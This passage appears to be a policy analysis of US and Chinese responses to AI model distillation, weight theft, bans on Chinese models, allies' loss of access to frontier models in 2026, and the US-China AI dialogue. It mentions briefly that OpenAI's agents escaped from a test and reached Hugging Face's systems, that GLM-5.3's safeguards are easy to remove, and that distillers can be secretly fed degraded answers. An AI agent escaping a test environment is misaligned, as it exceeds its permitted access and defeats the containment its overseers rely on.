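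| Response | Whom it binds | What someone must show | Where it stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Officials, who must identify offenders and consider sanctions; then anyone who deals with a sanctioned company | That a Chinese or Russian entity improperly extracted a model's abilities | Through the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April; not law by mid-November |
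| Entity List designation | Exporters of goods and technology covered by the EAR | Specific facts that give reasonable cause to see a security or foreign policy risk | Available without a new law; Zhipu listed since January 2025 |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | No company; it gives a government standards body two tasks | Nothing | Referred to the House Science Committee |
| Companies' own defences | Their customers | Whatever the company thinks is enough | In use |

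Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsored H.R. 8283, and Moolenaar co-sponsored it. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reported that, under a draft, officials would consider putting offenders on the Entity List or using the emergency economic powers that a 1977 law gives the president. The draft also encouraged a centre where companies could, with the government's help, share information about distillation.

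The main objection is that the bill relies too much on companies' terms of service. 何 (2026) summarises the criticism in the Taiwanese news article *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*. Terms of service are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, so a company could in effect rewrite the conditions for federal sanctions. Critics wanted the bill to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also wanted the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each company it named, because the government might otherwise rely on a competitor's claims.

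Both changes would improve the bill. Fraud is easier to prove than intent to copy, and a rule based on fraud would not cover researchers who break a contract term while testing a model's safety. The companies would find a public summary harder to accept because it could show distillers how they were caught, but a short summary could leave out detection methods.

*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), a student journal article, supports the bill on the grounds that it and Entity List sanctions would give the United States longer to develop its models safely. That depends on whether sanctions deter copying, because they come after a company has already collected the models' answers. Sanctions do not appear to have deterred Zhipu, which had been on the Entity List for 19 months when it announced GLM-5.3 and, according to the agencies, had spent part of that time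 distilling American models.

The Entity List restricts exports, and on BIS's old reading a customer who queries a model remotely doesn't receive an export. The China committee wanted the Commerce Department to consider listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Listing them would make it harder for them to buy American goods, but they already need licences for the best chips. Emergency powers could do more by barring Americans from doing any business with a company. They could also affect American companies that pay a Chinese developer for a commercial licence.

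The AI Cyber Defense Act avoids these problems because it requires much less. Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced it with George Whitesides, a California Democrat. One of the sponsors told CyberScoop (*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026) that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American AI companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. According to the Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI, would have 180 days to work with companies to define a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing one. NIST would also have to set up a roundtable on using AI for defence.

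Voluntary standards won't stop Moonshot, but NIST could provide the agreed definition that H.R. 8283 and the companies' own rules both need, one that doesn't depend on any company's terms of service. The two bills would work better together than alone.

For now, the companies do most of the work of stopping distillation. They close suspicious accounts and hide most of their models' reasoning, and by April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect distillation. The agencies advised companies to look for accounts that run around the clock without the pauses of a human user, or that reach their usage limit as soon as they are opened. They also suggested giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers or moving them to a weaker model, without telling the distillers.

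Secretly giving worse answers could work well against a distiller, who would have to find the bad examples among millions. But it could also affect honest customers, because companies and researchers who test models can send enormous numbers of requests too. Suppose that 1 per cent of 10,000 heavy accounts belong to distillers, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 2 per cent of the rest. It would flag 90 distillers and 198 legitimate customers, so more than two-thirds of the accounts getting worse answers would be legitimate. These numbers are invented, but the problem is real whenever distillers are rare. A security team that unknowingly received weaker answers might miss a flaw. The agencies said that companies should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but a company can do this only if it knows who they are.

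### Stolen weights

None of these four responses covers the theft of weights. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote letters about it on 30 September. Theft and hacking laws already forbid taking the weights, but developers don't have to meet any of RAND's five security levels.

No foreign state has been publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a leading American model. Nobody has shown that a state was behind the leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models. The former Google engineer convicted in January took files about infrastructure rather than a model, and the people who gained access to Mythos in April did not get the weights.

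The distillation charges are weak evidence that Chinese companies did not have stolen weights. A company with Fable's weights could generate as many answers as it liked on its own chips, without needing false accounts, proxies or software to avoid detection. But an intelligence service that had stolen a model might not share it with a commercial laboratory, especially if it wanted to keep the theft secret.

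The absence of a public case is only mildly reassuring. RAND's experts had warned that such attacks rarely become public, and a developer might not know its weights had been stolen. Even if it knew, Congress might not find out unless the company chose to disclose the theft. The incident reports in the FRONTIER Act would fix that last problem, which seems better than waiting for companies to answer letters.

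### Objections to bans on Chinese models

The most obvious objection to banning Chinese models is cost. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API, according to Uren, who adds that the committees did not work out what it costs companies to run open-weight models themselves. A company that has to rent and maintain its own hardware could save less, but the saving is still large enough to matter, particularly to small companies. CIW's *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains* reported that in late 2025, 16 to 24 per cent of start-ups seeking money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were using Chinese open-weight models.

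Besides price, open-weight models attract companies because they can be retrained on a company's own data. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility" by comparison. Cursor told them that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. But Cursor belongs to SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, so it has an alternative that most companies lack.

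The committees admitted that the United States has no open-weight model that matches the Chinese ones on price and performance. A ban before such a model exists would push users towards closed American services, which cost more and which a company or the government can switch off, as Fable's customers found in June. Uren thought building a domestic alternative was the best idea in the report. But if American developers make open-weight models by distilling American frontier models with permission, they will be giving the results to everyone, including Chinese laboratories and hackers. The better these models are at hacking, the more they will undermine the purpose of the controls on distillation.

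The security argument for a ban is also weaker than the chairmen suggested. Moolenaar told Jones that Chinese models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities", and the report warns that ordinary tests may not find them. Uren called this "a bit handwavy", because any AI system might have faults that are hard to detect. DoorDash said it treated all its models' output as untrusted and checked the model files for tampering. A company that runs the weights on its own servers also doesn't have to send customers' data to China, as it would if it used the developer's own service.

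A fault nobody can test for is arguably a good reason to keep a model out of a power station's controls. That supports the narrower bans on federal systems and sensitive infrastructure, but not a general ban, which the committees didn't propose. Even a narrow ban would need an exception for research. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are the government's best evidence about what Chinese models can do, and a contractor that couldn't run the models for federal work couldn't help with such tests. Academics who study open models under federal contracts could also be prevented from running them.

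Any ban also needs a definition of "Chinese model". The chairmen compared the problem to that of Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress eventually set aside $5 billion to remove. They conceded that models are harder to trace, because someone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. Anysphere released its Composer 2 coding model in March and disclosed only later that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi. A federal contractor using Composer 2 before the disclosure could have violated such a ban without knowing it.

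A rule could require developers to declare which models they started from. It would identify the models used by companies that report honestly, like Anysphere, but a dishonest company could leave Kimi off the list, and a model distilled from Kimi's answers would contain none of Kimi's weights. Officials would have to decide whether to treat a distilled model as Chinese, even if an American company had trained it in the United States.

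## How China and US allies see the same danger, April to December 2026

The Chinese government was also worried about American models. On 13 September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on the dangers of AI in the journal of the country's internet regulator. His ministry runs China's intelligence and secret police service. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reported that the article named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Chen thought these models made it much easier to find flaws, write malware and turn both into weapons, which he called a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities.

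*China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) quotes Chen as saying that "some countries and organizations" could now find many flaws, link them into a route through a network and complete complex attacks, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. In June, Andy Ogles had given his subcommittee almost the same warning, but with a Chinese hacker as the attacker.

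Chen did not claim that anyone had used either model against China, gave no example of an attack, and did not discuss how China uses AI in its own hacking. Hacking was the second of the six risks he listed. The first was a threat to "political security" from hostile forces using AI to spread rumours cheaply, and the others included espionage and American technology controls.

The fear of Mythos seems to have been genuine, because Chinese officials had expressed it privately two months earlier. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* repeats a Reuters report in which two sources said the officials feared the United States would use Mythos to find software flaws and attack Chinese interests. The officials had some reason for this fear, since the NSA was already using the model and the NSA's director also runs US Cyber Command. Zhou Hongyi, founder of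 the Chinese security company 360, argued that China should build its own Mythos. He would benefit from that, but his demand supports the House members' claim in May that China would try to get a comparable system.

But Chinese hackers could do a lot without Mythos. Days before Chen's article, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to find several zero-days in a major security product. According to Martin, Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

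### Beijing's replies and its own possible controls

Beijing dismissed the distillation charges in April as groundless. In September, Chen criticised foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems" and called AI an "international public good" that could help poorer countries catch up.

Beijing was firmer about the November rule on rented chips. The commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule took effect two days later, on the day President Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen. China's official summary of the meeting didn't mention chips. It quoted Xi as saying the two countries should avoid escalation and manage the differences they could not yet resolve.

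China was also considering export controls. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed the idea with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. According to Outlook India, the commerce ministry led the talks, and the limits could apply to closed models, open-weight models and models still in development. Officials also suggested punishing the theft or leaking of AI technology under national security law and restricting who could invest in Chinese AI start-ups. The sources did not know whether or when the limits would take effect.

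They were evidently not blocking major releases that summer. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, and Z.ai, which had taken part in the talks, published GLM-5.3's in late August. Strict limits would also conflict with Chen's talk of a public good and with the State Council's wish for international influence through open-source AI. But the Chinese government could change its mind quickly, especially if someone used a Chinese open-weight model to attack China.

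Such limits would give American officials part of what they want, because new Chinese models would be harder for foreign criminals to get. They would also take away US allies' main alternative to American models.

### What the allies lost in June

America's allies face many of the same attackers as the United States but need American permission to use the strongest defensive models. Before June they had some access to Mythos. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, and on 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Access for testing is much less useful than access for defence, because it lets a British institute measure how well a model attacks a simulated network but doesn't let hospitals or power companies use the model to check their own systems.

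Ten days after Anthropic's announcement, the Commerce Department's directive required a licence for every foreign user, with no exception for allies. British users lost the models along with everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski note that companies using the models through the big cloud platforms lost them at the same time, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic and the platforms could do nothing about it. They add that French President Macron spoke out against European governments relying on AI that could disappear overnight.

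The first exemptions went to trusted American organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable became available to everyone again on 1 July, but Outlook India later reported that Mythos was still limited to selected American organisations. By contrast, Japan's AI Safety Institute could test GLM-5.3 in the autumn without asking Washington or Beijing, because its weights were public.

Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey, argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence. Attackers can use false accounts or open-weight models, so an export rule does little to stop them. Defenders in an allied country mostly obey the law and use ordinary commercial accounts, so the same rule can cut them off within hours. That country's defenders could then have worse models than its attackers, who would still have nearly the best ones.

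The attacks are also cheap. In March, Britain's NCSC found that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model 18 months earlier, at about £65 per attempt.

The argument is sound, but it overstates the current danger. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves say that most successful intrusions still result from basic security failings, and the Korean bank breaches fit that pattern. They add that much defensive work, such as sorting through logs and deciding which patches to install first, doesn't need a frontier model.

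Allies also benefit when others have access. Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 flaws in Firefox, which made everyone in Britain and Japan who installed the update safer. But outsiders' patches can't help with software that only one country uses, such as a tax authority's old payment system. Few outsiders will ever look for flaws in those systems, and losing access would hurt an ally most there.

### How much a country can build for itself

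Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that almost no country can train its own frontier model, which would be the obvious remedy. They cite a CNAS index in which the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI and produced all fifty top-ranked models. The cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020.

Britain and the European Union are building AI computing power on a smaller scale than the leading AI companies. The British government has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing power twentyfold by 2030. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer uses about 5 megawatts of electricity, and a single frontier training cluster uses 25 to 35 times as much. The EU wants to raise €200 billion for AI, part of which would fund four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each. Elon Musk's Colossus 2 already has some 550,000.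 The EU would also have to import its chips.

Much of this spending replaces one dependence with another. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects in the CNAS index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, but it got its American chips by accepting US export conditions and limits on working with China.

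Cheaper options protect against some kinds of denial. The costs below are Woodward and Rogoyski's rough estimates.

| Option | Cost | What a foreign government could still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Running open-weight or licensed models on computers in the country | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | New chips and future models |
| Adapting an open-weight model to national needs | Under $10 million per model | Better models to start from |
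| Testing models independently and training staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Early access to closed models |
| Training a frontier model | $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027, and $3 billion to $5 billion for a cluster of 100,000 chips | Chips |

For most countries, the first option is the best protection against another shutdown. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep copies of the weights, because a download site can close as easily as an API, and to practise switching to them. Governments would still need the hardware to run the weights, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for K3.

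An ally would also get a weaker model, because K3 was far behind the leading American models at building exploits. That would make it a poor substitute for checking which flaws an attacker could really use. GLM-5.3 was much better at building exploits. Its safeguards are easy to remove, but that matters less to a defender who controls access to the model.

Washington might try to restrict this alternative too. After reports in July that it was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, an association of small technology companies wrote to the administration on behalf of 179 founders and member companies to oppose restrictions on publishing open-weight models. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Woodward and Rogoyski worry that the United States could end up controlling both of its allies'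 options. That seems unlikely for weights already stored in Paris or Tokyo, because no American rule can delete them, but allied companies that run them on rented American cloud servers would be exposed to restrictions.

### The comparison with satellite navigation

Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with GPS, the American satellite navigation system. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and after that it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe and China then built systems of their own, called Galileo and BeiDou, and Russia restored its older one, GLONASS. Together the three cost tens of billions of dollars.

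Russia and China would probably have wanted their own satellite navigation systems for their armed forces in any case. Galileo is the better comparison, because Europe paid for it despite decades of alliance with Washington. The motives are similar. The mere possibility of losing GPS worried European governments, and in June 2026 allies actually lost access to Fable and Mythos.

It works much less well as a forecast of what allies will build. Galileo began offering services in 2016, and it remains useful as long as Europe maintains it, because a position accurate to a metre is as good now as it was then. A frontier model can fall behind within months. Suppose that the final training run of a leading model costs $1 billion in 2027 and that the cost then grows by a factor *g* each year. Matching the leaders from 2027 to 2030 would cost, in billions of dollars,

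1 + g + g² + g³

This comes to about $23 billion if g is 2.4, the average growth rate since 2016, and about $60 billion if it is 3.5. Either sum is comparable to the combined cost of the three satellite systems, and it covers four years of training runs but not the failed experiments or most of the staff. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that growth may slow, but the country would still have to keep paying.

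Europe could also build its own satellites, while a European model would need chips subject to American export rules. In 2000, nobody was offering a free navigation system nearly equivalent to GPS. Today an ally can download GLM-5.3, so fear of another shutdown is more likely to push allies towards Chinese open-weight models than towards building a European equivalent of Mythos. Allies adopting Chinese models would arguably be a worse result for Washington than Galileo was.

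The comparison also weakens one of Woodward and Rogoyski's own recommendations, that allies negotiate standing guarantees with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allied defenders. They explain Galileo by saying that such assurances "are never fully credible". Guarantees would still help in ordinary disputes like the one in June, when a rule written in advance might have kept allied hospitals and power companies connected. But they would help least in a serious crisis, so a country should negotiate for them and also keep its own fallback.

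### The US-China dialogue

Meanwhile, the United States and China agreed at their May summit in Beijing to start new talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). The article also reports that former American officials thought the talks could teach Washington about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first session in September as part of the two countries' trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

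During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to make the dialogue regular, hold the next round in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

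A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had yet said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

In an interview after the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement was not in any written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. In the same interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against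 "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using.

*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news outlet UDN, gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the US-China AI dialogue. Neither government appears to have published any results from that round by early December.

Neither side's announcements mention distillation or the theft of model weights. The incident channel would be poorly suited to both problems, because a government that had stolen a model would not report it. The United States can already complain about distillation through its diplomats, as it did in April, and China rejects the charge. A serious agreement on copying would probably have to cover the chip controls that China wants lifted, which the United States had just tightened.

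Models that are good at hacking are a better subject for the dialogue. If a Chinese laboratory's agents escaped from a test and reached an American company's systems, as OpenAI's did with Hugging Face in July, a quick warning could keep Washington from mistaking the accident for an attack by the Chinese state. Sharing tests would be harder, because the American benchmark for hacking ability is classified and each government would suspect the other of using shared tasks to improve its own models.

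In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. For open-weight models, the period before release is the last chance to act. Zhipu had already delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to do safety work, though no treaty required it. Under a shared minimum period for testing and warning defenders, Chinese laboratories would have to do a little more than that, and Washington would not have to relax its chip rules. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
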